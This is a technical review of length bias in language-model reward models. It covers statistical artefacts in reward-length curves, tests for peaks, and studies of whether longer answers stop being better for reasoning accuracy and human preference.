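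The LOWESS results are also weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Because RewardBench is small, Huang and colleagues fitted each local line to 90% of the data, which smooths away any narrow bend. When they varied that fraction from 10% to 100%, the average gain stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points. As with FiMi-RM, the correction worked about equally well whether or not the curve could follow narrow bends.

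Both methods fit the curve to answers pooled across prompts, so the corrections may not carry over to best-of-N, as Fein and colleagues point out. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) partly addresses this by measuring each answer's reward and length relative to the mean and spread of a reference policy's answers to the same prompt. A 400-token report may then count as short, and a 100-token answer to a trivia question as long. This removes the offsets between prompts, but the method then fits a single straight line to the adjusted values, which can't show a peak. Applying LOWESS to the adjusted values would address both problems.

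A higher benchmark score can't show whether a correction removed bias or substance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the policy towards another flaw, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. That evidence has to come from the answers a policy produces when it optimises the corrected reward. The best-of-8 and DPO results for FiMi-RM provide some of it. They include the length and win rate of such answers, but not whether other flaws, such as overconfidence, became more common.

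### How far the evidence for a fall reaches

Some of the 33 reward models on RewardBench gave lower rewards to longer answers overall. This is weak evidence that reward eventually falls with length, because the better answer on that benchmark tends to be shorter and an accurate reward model should show the same pattern. The harmlessness model of Singhal and colleagues also favoured shorter answers. In both cases the evidence is a single negative correlation, which doesn't show that reward rises with length and then falls.

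*LaSeR* (2025) plots a score that keeps rising with length within a single prompt, but this score tends to grow with length by construction. The score, called the implicit reward, is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under a trained model and its probability under the base model. Across 32 solutions to one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rises with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tend to end with higher scores. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and when the trained model writes the text itself, the expected contribution of each token is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An ordinary reward model instead computes one number at the final token, so the result is little evidence about whether ordinary reward models keep rewarding length.

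That leaves the curve from Zhao and colleagues as the main direct observation of reward rising and then falling with length. The fall is slight, it begins somewhere between 100 and 300 tokens, and the first version of the paper did not report it. Whether the fall is statistically distinguishable from a flat line is a separate question. The fall was also too weak to stop the uncorrected reward models from favouring longer text. In best-of-8 sampling, they picked answers averaging 148 and 179 tokens, against 125 and 123 for the corrected models.

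Three hundred tokens is roughly 225 English words, and many policies write more than that. When Huang and colleagues trained four policies with DPO on uncorrected rewards, the policies' answers averaged between 2,106 and 2,438 characters on AlpacaEval. That is about 490 to 570 tokens at 4.3 characters per token, the ratio in the Qwen best-of-8 results. Zhao and colleagues' curve ends well before those lengths, so it can't show whether the slight dip deepens, levels off or reverses.

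## Ways a curve can bend without a preference about length

A length-reward curve can rise and then fall even if the reward model favours the longer answer on every prompt. The bend can come from mixing different prompts, too few long answers, software that cuts answers off, or long answers that are broken in some way. Researchers can check for each of these, then test whether any remaining fall is more than noise.

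### Mixing prompts

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token on every prompt. Answers to easy prompts are 100 to 300 tokens long and score 0.01L, where L is the length in tokens. Answers to hard prompts are 300 to 500 tokens long and score 0.01L − 4. Both groups have the same number of answers, spread evenly over their length ranges.

| Answer length | Prompts | Average reward | Average after subtracting each prompt's mean reward |
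|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | Easy | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 200–300 | Easy | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 300–400 | Hard | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 400–500 | Hard | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curve pooled across prompts peaks between 200 and 300 tokens and then drops by 3 points. A straight line fitted to all the answers falls by 0.005 per token, although reward rises by 0.01 per token within every prompt.

Subtracting only each prompt's mean reward leaves a false drop at 300 tokens, as the last column shows, because the easy and hard prompts still occupy different parts of the length axis. Subtracting each prompt's mean length as well puts all the answers on one rising line, where an answer 50 tokens longer than its prompt's average scores 0.5 points above that prompt's average. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) subtracts both means in the same way for length and correctness, using 16 solutions per question, because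 harder questions may draw solutions that are both longer and less accurate.

Real reward models have offsets large enough to matter. *Poolwise* measured the share of variation in reward that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, much of the variation still lay between the groups of answers to the original prompts, so the offsets must come partly from the answers, perhaps from their subject matter. The offsets could also have affected the FiMi-RM curve, which pools prompts.

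Pooling responses across prompts can also hide a penalty on length. Fein and colleagues found that some newer models penalise wordy solutions to arithmetic problems, but one of these models had a pooled correlation of +0.267 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The older model that favoured wordy solutions had a pooled correlation of +0.611. Within prompts, the correlations for the five models they tested averaged only 0.10 in absolute value, though on a different set of prompts.

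The opposite error is also possible, where reward peaks sharply on every prompt but the pooled curve shows no peak. Suppose reward is 2 − |L − P|/100, where L is the answer's length and P is the peak length, which is 200 tokens on half of the prompts and 400 on the rest. If every prompt has answers of all lengths up to 400 tokens, and the two halves count equally at each length, the pooled curve rises until 200 tokens and is flat from there to 400.

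| Answer length | Reward when P = 200 | Reward when P = 400 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average rises until 200 tokens and then stays flat, so it looks like the curve of a model whose scores don't depend on length beyond that point. Subtracting each prompt's mean score can't recover the peaks, because the two groups of curves have different shapes.

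*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found such a mixture of shapes in the accuracy of language models. It measured the length of each solution relative to the mean and spread of the correct solutions to the same question, and plotted easy, partly solvable and very hard questions separately. Accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length on the partly solvable questions, but barely changed with length on the other two groups. For reward models, it would be most informative to fit a separate curve to each prompt, which takes dozens of answers per prompt (Fein and colleagues sampled 64).

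Even answers to the same prompt can differ in more than length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that a model's longer solutions are disproportionately its harder, more error-prone attempts. Length and accuracy correlated at −0.252 in ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model, but the relation almost vanished among solutions that followed the same plan at different lengths. A reward model that rewarded only correctness would therefore have scored the longer solutions in the ordinary samples lower on average.

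### Few answers at the long end

The right-hand end of a curve often depends on only a few answers. Suppose rewards within each length bin have a standard deviation of 2. If the last bin holds 9 answers and the one before it holds 400, their averages have standard errors of 0.67 and 0.1, so a drop of a full point between them is only about 1.5 standard errors. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) shows the same problem in plots of failure rates against the length of mathematics problems, where the error bars widen and the averages fluctuate more as the data become sparse.

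Noise also tends to create peaks. If reward is flat over the last five bins and all five are equally noisy, the highest average will be in the last bin only one time in five. The other four times, the plot will seem to peak and then decline.

Answers to the same prompt tell us less about the average reward than the same number of answers to different prompts, because the prompt raises or lowers all their rewards together. Suppose the bin of longest answers contains 40 answers, ten from each of four prompts, and half of the variation in reward lies between prompts. The bin's average reward is then about as precise as an average of 7 answers to 7 different prompts. A plot should therefore give the number of prompts in each bin as well as the number of answers.

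Putting the same number of answers in each bin avoids a thin tail, although the last bin may cover a very wide range of lengths. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) used ten such bins for solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth bins and 44.4% in the longest. That fall is too large to be noise, but each bin mixes different problems, and harder problems may draw longer solutions. The paper interprets unusually long solutions as a sign that the model is struggling. Either way, a reward model that scored only correctness would produce a curve that rises and then falls on these solutions.

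### Input limits

Software for reward models usually sets a maximum input length, which can cover the prompt and the answer together. *Poolwise* removes text from the end of inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. An example in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, sets the limit at 550 tokens. The *reward trainer* in TRL, an open-source training library, has a default limit of 1,024 tokens and drops a training pair if either sequence is longer, so the trained model's scores for longer sequences are extrapolations.

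Cutting an answer short before scoring it can flatten the curve or make it fall. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a 300-token prompt, the reward model receives only the first 724 tokens of a 1,500-token answer. If a researcher plots that score at 1,500 tokens, the text beyond the cut has no effect on it, so the curve tends to level off whatever the model prefers. If the model also gives lower scores to answers that stop in mid-sentence, the curve falls.

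Cutting off long answers can also produce a gradual fall. If the prompt and answer together are limited to 1,024 tokens and prompts vary from 100 to 600 tokens, the software cuts answers at lengths between 424 and 924 tokens. The fall is then spread over 500 tokens and looks like a natural bend. To detect this, a researcher can count tokens before and after cutting, exclude the shortened answers, and repeat the measurement with a higher limit if the model accepts one. If the bend moves with the limit, the software is causing it.

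Cutting even a few tokens can affect the reward. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that wrongly removed the last tokens of its input. Common reward-model code looks for an end marker among those tokens to determine where to read the reward.

### Answers without an ending

A language model finishes an answer by producing an end token. If it reaches its output limit first, the answer has no end token and often stops mid-sentence. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that 26.5% to 28.5% of answers in training hit a limit of 5,120 tokens, and that about half of each batch stayed unfinished under a limit of 4,096.

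*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. As usual, the reward model was trained only on its output at the final token, here the end token. Its untrained outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. If an answer had no end token, the code used the output at its last token instead, so the answer usually got a negative score.

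In one of their examples, a summary that ends "leave me alone?" scores 0.65 at the end token. The output is −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone" and 0.24 at the question mark. Cutting the summary after "leave" would therefore lower its score by 5.28 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the complete summary would have a 99.5% chance of being preferred to the cut one, although they differ by only three tokens of text and the end token.

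A large enough penalty for unfinished answers can make a rising curve fall at the end. Suppose finished answers score 0.01 points per token, the output limit is 400 tokens, and an unfinished answer loses 5 points. Finished answers average 2.5 between 200 and 300 tokens, and 3.5 between 300 and 400. But if 60% of the answers in the last bin are unfinished, each of those scores 4 − 5 = −1, and the bin average falls to 0.8.

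Developers know that these scores are unreliable and often replace or adjust them during training.

- Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues give every summary without an end token a reward of −1. They note that this also encourages shorter summaries.
- *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a large negative number, such as −10.
- Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score.
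- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents with scoring rubrics, gives incomplete runs −0.5 in place of the rubric score.
- An early draft of Lambert's RLHF Book advises scoring an answer only if it has an end token.

Some methods instead increase the penalty gradually as an answer approaches the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

penalty = λ · max(0, (L − L_safe) / (L_max − L_safe)),

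where L_max is the limit, L_safe is the length at which the penalty starts, and λ is its size at the limit. With λ = 1, L_safe = 800 and L_max = 1,000, an answer of 900 tokens loses half a point and an answer of 1,000 tokens loses a full point. Training logs may record the reward after such adjustments. A curve drawn from them can then fall near the limit because the developers designed it to, so a study of the reward model needs the score from before any penalty.

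A cluster of answers at exactly the maximum length suggests that the limit cut some of them off. A simple check is to remove every answer without an end token, though this also removes most of the longest answers. Scores may still fall with length after this check. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer solutions on six mathematics benchmarks contained more errors even when they were complete and well short of the limit. That result concerns accuracy, but it means that unfinished answers are not the only reason long answers score badly.

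### Loops and runaway text

Some answers are very long because the policy failed to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trace one cause to a common shortcut in training code, which uses the end token as padding to make all examples in a batch the same length. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end token, and the policy never learns to finish. It then often continues past the end of the summary.

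In one example, an untrained base model asked to summarise a post about a relationship repeated variations on one sentence about a bad match until it reached the length limit. A reward model scored this output −6.72, compared with −1.66 for the human-written summary and 2.87 for one from the trained policy. The base model's output was the longest of the three, but it was also repetitive, off the point and unfinished, so its low score is weak evidence that the reward model penalises length.

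Difficult tasks can also bend the curve. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks, and the paper attributes them to a collapse in reasoning. If most of the longest responses in a sample are failures like these, a reward model may be right to score them low. The curve then reflects how the policy that wrote them fails, and the same reward model could give a different curve for a policy that writes long answers well.

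To separate repetition from length, a researcher could measure the share of each answer's ten-word sequences that occur more than once, then redraw the curve without the most repetitive answers. Off-topic text is harder to find automatically, so someone should also read a sample from the longest bin. If the fall disappears when the repetitive and off-topic answers are removed, length itself did not cause it.

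### Testing for a rise followed by a fall

Researchers often look for a peak by fitting a quadratic curve, r = a + bL + cL², and checking whether c is significantly negative. A negative c means the curve bends downwards, but its peak, at −b/(2c), may lie beyond the longest answer in the data.

A quadratic can also show a fall that doesn't exist. Suppose reward equals the natural logarithm of length, which always rises, and the lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 tokens. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at about 800 tokens. Between there and 1,000 tokens, it falls by about 0.2, while the true reward rises by 0.22. More data would not remove the false fall, because this is already the best fit a quadratic can give. *Two Lines*, a 2018 paper by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, notes that quadratic fits can have a false-positive rate of 100% in cases like this.

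The shorter answers cause the false fall among the longer ones. A quadratic can't rise and then stay level, so if it fits a steep rise and the flattening after it, it must eventually turn down. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, illustrates this with a study that reported a peak in workers' creativity at moderate use of AI. The lowest part of the seven-point scale for AI use held 38% of the data, and the highest part held less than 10%. Dropping the low values removed the apparent fall at the top, although the data there had not changed. Length data often have the same imbalance, with many short answers and few long ones.

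Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, a paper published in a journal in 2010, offer a stricter test based on the slopes at both ends of the data. For a rise followed by a fall, the fitted slope must be significantly positive at the shortest length and significantly negative at the longest:

b + 2cL_min > 0 and b + 2cL_max < 0.

Each condition has to pass its own one-sided test, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. Testing at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the peak lies inside the range of the data.

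The test has been applied to a claim that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data from 29 countries, the squared term was clearly significant (t = 2.89). The negative slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, so the fall was just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.033).

But the test still assumes that the fitted form is correct. In the logarithm example, the quadratic has a slope of about −0.002 per token at 1,000 tokens, and with enough answers the test would find this false fall significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, makes the same objection and proposes fitting two straight lines, one to low values and one to high values. His test finds a peak if the first line rises, the second falls and each slope is significant. The relation doesn't have to be straight, because each line estimates the average slope in its region. In the logarithm example,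 both lines would rise, so the test would find no peak.

The result depends on the breakpoint between low and high values. The R function *twolines* fits a smooth curve, finds its most extreme interior point, and then adjusts the breakpoint to give the weaker line more statistical power. The two lines must be allowed to have a gap between them, because forcing them to meet can produce many false positives. Uneven noise can also produce them. In one example, the false-positive rate was about 20% until Simonsohn switched to robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere. Reward data also need robust standard errors if scores vary more among long answers.

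The two-lines test doesn't protect against pooling. In the example with easy and hard prompts, if the breakpoint is at 250 tokens, the first line rises by 0.01 per token, but the second falls by about 0.005 because it crosses the drop between the two groups. With enough data, the test would detect a fall that occurs on no individual prompt. Giving each prompt its own constant in the regression removes the offsets, and both slopes are then 0.01.

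The margin of error also has to reflect the grouping of answers by prompt. One way is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each, and rerun the whole analysis, including the choice of breakpoint, repeating the process a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of the resulting slopes lies above zero for the first line and below zero for the second, the rise and the fall are unlikely to depend on a few unusual prompts. *Poolwise* resamples prompts this way to test how well reward models select data, and repeats the selection in each resample. When it compares training methods, it also resamples the training runs. A claim that a training method produces a peak would also need several runs, since one trained network could be an exception.

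A small fall takes a lot of data to detect. Suppose the answers beyond the breakpoint are independent and spread evenly from 300 to 800 tokens, and their rewards vary around the line with a standard deviation of 2. With 500 answers, a fall of about 0.6 points over that range would equal two standard errors. Detecting a fall of 0.2 points would take about 5,000 answers.

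## Where longer answers stop being better

A length-reward curve can also fall because long answers to a prompt are worse than medium ones and the reward model correctly scores them lower. The clearest evidence that long answers can be worse comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Human judges' preference for longer answers weakens as answers grow, but there is little sign that it reverses.

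### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

Reinforcement learning often makes models write longer reasoning before they answer. To see whether the extra text helps, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained small models with length controls of different kinds and strengths. One of these gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer

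1 − α · sigmoid((L − m) / s),

where L is its length, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a correct answer of average length gets 0.75, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.56.

In the ICML 2026 version of the study, accuracy peaked at an intermediate average length in both mathematics and code. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when they averaged more than 12,000. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is about one and a half problems, but most of the other tests showed the same pattern. For the one model that Nohara and colleagues checked, the peak remained when they doubled the length limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so cut-off answers don't explain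 it.

They also measured mode accuracy, which is how often the most common answer to a problem was correct, using up to 64 answers per problem. Mode accuracy mostly kept rising with length, even where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell. The two can diverge because ordinary accuracy counts every answer. Suppose that at medium length a policy solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B 30% of the time, and half of its answers to B are the same wrong number. Its accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right only for A. At greater length it solves A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its accuracy has dropped to 50%, but its most common answer is now right for both problems.

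So the long-reasoning policies did worse mainly because their answers were more scattered, and not because they settled on wrong answers. Nohara and colleagues build on a simple theory by Ghosal and colleagues, in which both the policy's answers and the reward follow bell curves. The expected reward is then proportional to

(1/√V) · exp(−d² / 2V),

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and V is the sum of their variances. If longer reasoning reduces d from 3 to 2 but raises V from 9 to 25, the expression falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The typical answer is closer to the target, but too many answers miss it.

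A reward model that scored only correctness would give these longer answers lower rewards, but whether they are worse in practice depends on how people use them. Someone who takes a single answer should prefer the medium length, but longer answers may work better for taking a majority vote over many samples. Each point on this curve comes from a separately trained policy, so the study doesn't show that shortening a particular answer would improve it.

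Results in the first version of the paper were less uniform. Of the two models it compared, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, had a peak in accuracy. Accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept rising with length. Nohara and colleagues suggested that a base model, which has had no such training, needs long exploratory answers to learn to reason. The later version dropped Qwen3-1.7B-Base from the main comparison, added two other models, and raised the training limit from the 8,000 tokens used for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 16,000 for all models. One of the new models, Qwen3-4B-Base, is also a base model but has a peak on AIME 2024, so the original explanation is incomplete at best. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy still rose throughout for both new models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.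 Perhaps even the longest answers on that test were too short to reach the peak.

Accuracy can also fall with length among solutions to the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled the lengths of the solutions to each AIME problem from 0 to 1 and found that accuracy rose and then fell with length for the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest solution to a question was more often correct than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points, even excluding unfinished solutions. Long attempts may be the ones where the model was already struggling, so it helps to change the length deliberately. *To Think or Not to Think* did this by rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for longer or shorter reasoning. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on some partly solvable questions and lowered it on others. Shorter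 reasoning tended to help on questions that the model had solved between a quarter and half of the time.

All of these results concern problems with one right answer, and most involve thousands of tokens of reasoning. They show that quality can peak, but they provide little evidence about chat answers of 100 to 300 tokens, where the curve from Zhao and colleagues flattens and dips.

### Do people stop preferring longer answers?

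Chat questions rarely have a single right answer, so the best available evidence of an answer's quality is what people choose. Some of the oldest data come from summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers predicted people's choices from which policy wrote each summary and from the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They set that logarithm to zero to estimate which policy people would prefer if both wrote equally long summaries. On news articles, longer summaries still got higher ratings, and the researchers concluded that their models would have done better by writing more.

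Other summary studies found weaker effects. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reports a correlation between length difference and votes of 0.17 on CNN articles and 0.02 on BBC articles. The instructions to judges may matter too. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), judges chose the summary that made better use of its length, and length then had no significant effect.

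The largest recent dataset suggests that the preference for longer answers levels off. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They adjusted for the models' identities, formatting and vocabulary, and split the votes by whether the answers were shorter or longer than the median of 691 tokens. Among short answers, one that was a standard deviation longer than its rival had 44.6% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Among long answers, the odds were only 6.3% higher, which would raise it to 51.5%. The average for long answers could still hide a fall among the very longest.

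*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, comes closest to a reversal. The longer answer's advantage grew with the difference in length, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words. The paper suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, since models were weaker in some of the languages. If so, the judges were reacting to bad content.

Experts' preferences can also change when weaker answers are made longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, and the lawyers preferred an "excellent" document to a weaker one 70.3% of the time. The size of the length gap made little difference. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones,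 which they left unchanged. The same lawyers now preferred the excellent documents only 43.7% of the time. The lawyers may have been swayed by length, or the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, and the researchers can't tell which.

People also don't always prefer what helps them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that accurately predicts such judgements will reward extra length that doesn't help the reader.

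A small experiment does find a peak in usefulness. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 people answers to reasoning questions, ranging from 42 to 150 words. Readers had an estimated 54% chance of noticing that a medium-length answer was wrong, compared with 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones. But only seven of the 15 answers contained errors, so each length group had just a few wrong answers, and differences between the questions could have produced the peak.

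### Prompts that call for different lengths

The length at which more text stops helping varies from prompt to prompt. For reasoning, *When More Is Less* finds that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also finds that the best length rises steadily from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the harder levels of the MATH dataset. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that even the problems within one test, AIME, have no single best length, because they differ in difficulty.

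Human preferences vary in the same way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to votes on models that search the web, and its coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for factual lookups. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares answers to the same prompt in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries. Length predicted ratings better than any other feature measured, and it mattered more for long prompts and controversial topics. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so a reward model that returns one score for everyone can't suit every reader.

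Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built this idea into a reward model. They distinguish questions that call for detail, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, from questions that call for a direct answer, such as what makes garlic spicy. Their reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y),

where q is a quality score, l is a length score and w is a weight that depends only on the prompt. Three small output layers on the same language model produce these numbers. Training pushes l to correlate with the number of tokens and q not to. Suppose a short answer has q = 1.2 and l = 0, and a long one has q = 1 and l = 1. With w = 0.1 the short answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1, while with w = 0.5 the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.2.

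They compared this adaptive method with two uniform corrections on WebGPT. One balances the training data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other, Odin, learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score. The last column below is the plain average of the two columns before it.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Average of the two |
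|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Both uniform corrections lowered overall accuracy, mostly because the longer answer wins more often in this dataset. When both kinds of pair count equally, as in the last column, the uniform corrections are about as accurate as the standard model, and the adaptive method is about 3 points better.

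Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column length-sensitive and those in the fourth length-neutral. They sorted the pairs by which answer had won, without looking at what the question required, so the table can't show that the model detects questions that need detail. A more relevant test covered four online forums, and the adaptive model relied on length more in those where human ratings were more closely tied to length.

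The advantage over a standard reward model is also inconsistent. The adaptive method beat both uniform corrections in all four further tests, two on other datasets and two with other base models. It beat the standard model in only one of them, and on Stack it scored 59.1% against the standard model's 60.7%. The method's design also makes it hard to give each prompt its own peak. Because l is trained to follow the token count, w(x) mostly changes how steeply the reward rises with length for a given prompt.

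If a reward model tracks substance, its score should peak at a shorter length for a factual lookup than for a request for analysis. In Search Arena, answers averaged 168 words for factual lookups and 393 for requests for analysis. If a reward model's curves for individual prompts all peak at 250 tokens, it has probably learned a bounded length preference or is hitting a software limit. A single peak in a pooled curve is weaker evidence, since averaging over prompts can create one.

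### What an unbiased reward model should do

Researchers disagree about the goal of correcting length bias. Some think reward should be unrelated to length, so that long and short answers get the same average score. Balancing the data, Odin and the LOWESS correction all aim at this or something close to it. Checking whether a reward model meets this goal is easy, because it requires only scores and token counts. Meeting the goal also removes an easy way for a policy to raise its reward, which is to write more.

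The other view is that length should have no effect once substance is fixed. Longer answers may then score higher on average, but only if they contain more substance. This view fits the evidence better, because short answers often leave out important points. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), after models learned that a user liked short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. A reward model that gave both sets of answers the same average score would fail to penalize that loss. But longer answers also make more claims and so have more chances to be wrong, a problem that also arises in training with rubrics.

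The Compar:IA data offer a rough test of the first view. The unadjusted ranking of models by votes had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.635 after Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together. The difference could be chance, and the adjustment covered more than length, but there is no sign that it made the ranking a better measure of ability.

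The second goal is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as substance. Testing it requires answers with the same content, but an example that helps a beginner may be padding for an expert. The prompt can also make length part of the task, for example by asking for one sentence. Under the annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings.

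Even when substance is held fixed, the ideal effect of length on reward may not be zero. Reading takes time, so most people would rather get the same information in 250 tokens than in 800. A reward model that scored the longer answer slightly lower would have a length bias by the usual definition, but it would serve users well.

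## Experiments that change length and hold content fixed

If a reward model scores an answer differently from a wordier version with the same content, the cause must be length or something that comes with it. But the clearest experiment of this kind compares only two lengths, and most ways of lengthening an answer also change its content.

### Short and wordy solutions to the same problem

Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a solution can vary in length without changing its final answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be wordier, which raised their average to 477 words.

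Five reward models scored all three solutions. Fein and colleagues counted how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, first with the correct solution in its concise form and then in its wordy form. The incorrect solution is the same both times, so any change in the count comes from rewriting the correct one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins | Change in points |
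|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a bias towards wordy text rather than an ability to recognise correct solutions. It would presumably have favoured a lengthened wrong solution too, but the experiment didn't include one.

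The four newer models did the opposite. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the wrong solution beat the concise correct one 18.8% of the time and the wordy correct one 43.8% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. That is plausible, since balancing data by length can train a model to score longer answers lower, but the experiment doesn't test the cause.

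These percentages show the direction of the effect but not its size in points of reward. If a concise, correct solution scores 3, its wordy version 1.5 and the incorrect solution 1, both correct versions score higher than the incorrect one, even though the rewrite lowered the score by 1.5 points.

The rewrites may also contain mistakes, since a small model that writes nearly three times as much has more chances to go wrong. Fein and colleagues report verifying the original solutions but not the rewrites. A reward model that scored only substance would rightly penalise new errors. But errors alone probably don't explain the results, because all the models scored the same rewrites and the best judges of correctness did not lose the most. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the most accurate on concise solutions, so it should have been good at noticing errors, but it lost much less than AllenAI-Llama-8B.

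The rewrite prompt also complicates the comparison, because it asked for more explanation of each step and additional context, not just longer sentences. If readers would value those explanations, the newer models penalise length even more than the table suggests, because the penalty outweighed a real improvement. Some of DeBERTa's gain could come from better explanations, although a model that can't recognise a correct solution is unlikely to judge explanations well.

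### Why the same model can reward longer answers overall

On RewardBench 2, the pooled correlation between reward and length was positive for all five models, including the four that penalised wordy solutions.

A single scoring rule can give longer answers higher scores on average and still penalize length when content is fixed. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.002 points per word, and answers with 300 extra words usually contain extra substance worth 1.5 points. The longer answers then score 0.9 points higher on average, but adding 300 words of padding to one of them lowers its score by 0.6 points. The pooled trend and the effect of length at fixed content have opposite signs, and both are correct. Offsets between prompts, and the difference between arithmetic and general questions, could widen the contrast.

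There is a similar contrast within GSM8K. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 solutions to each question from a smaller language model, without asking for any particular length, and correlated reward with length within each set of 64. The average correlation was 0.297 for DeBERTa, but between −0.024 and 0.030 for the four newer models. For those four, ordinary differences in length had almost no linear relation to reward, while a rewrite that nearly tripled the length lowered their accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 points.

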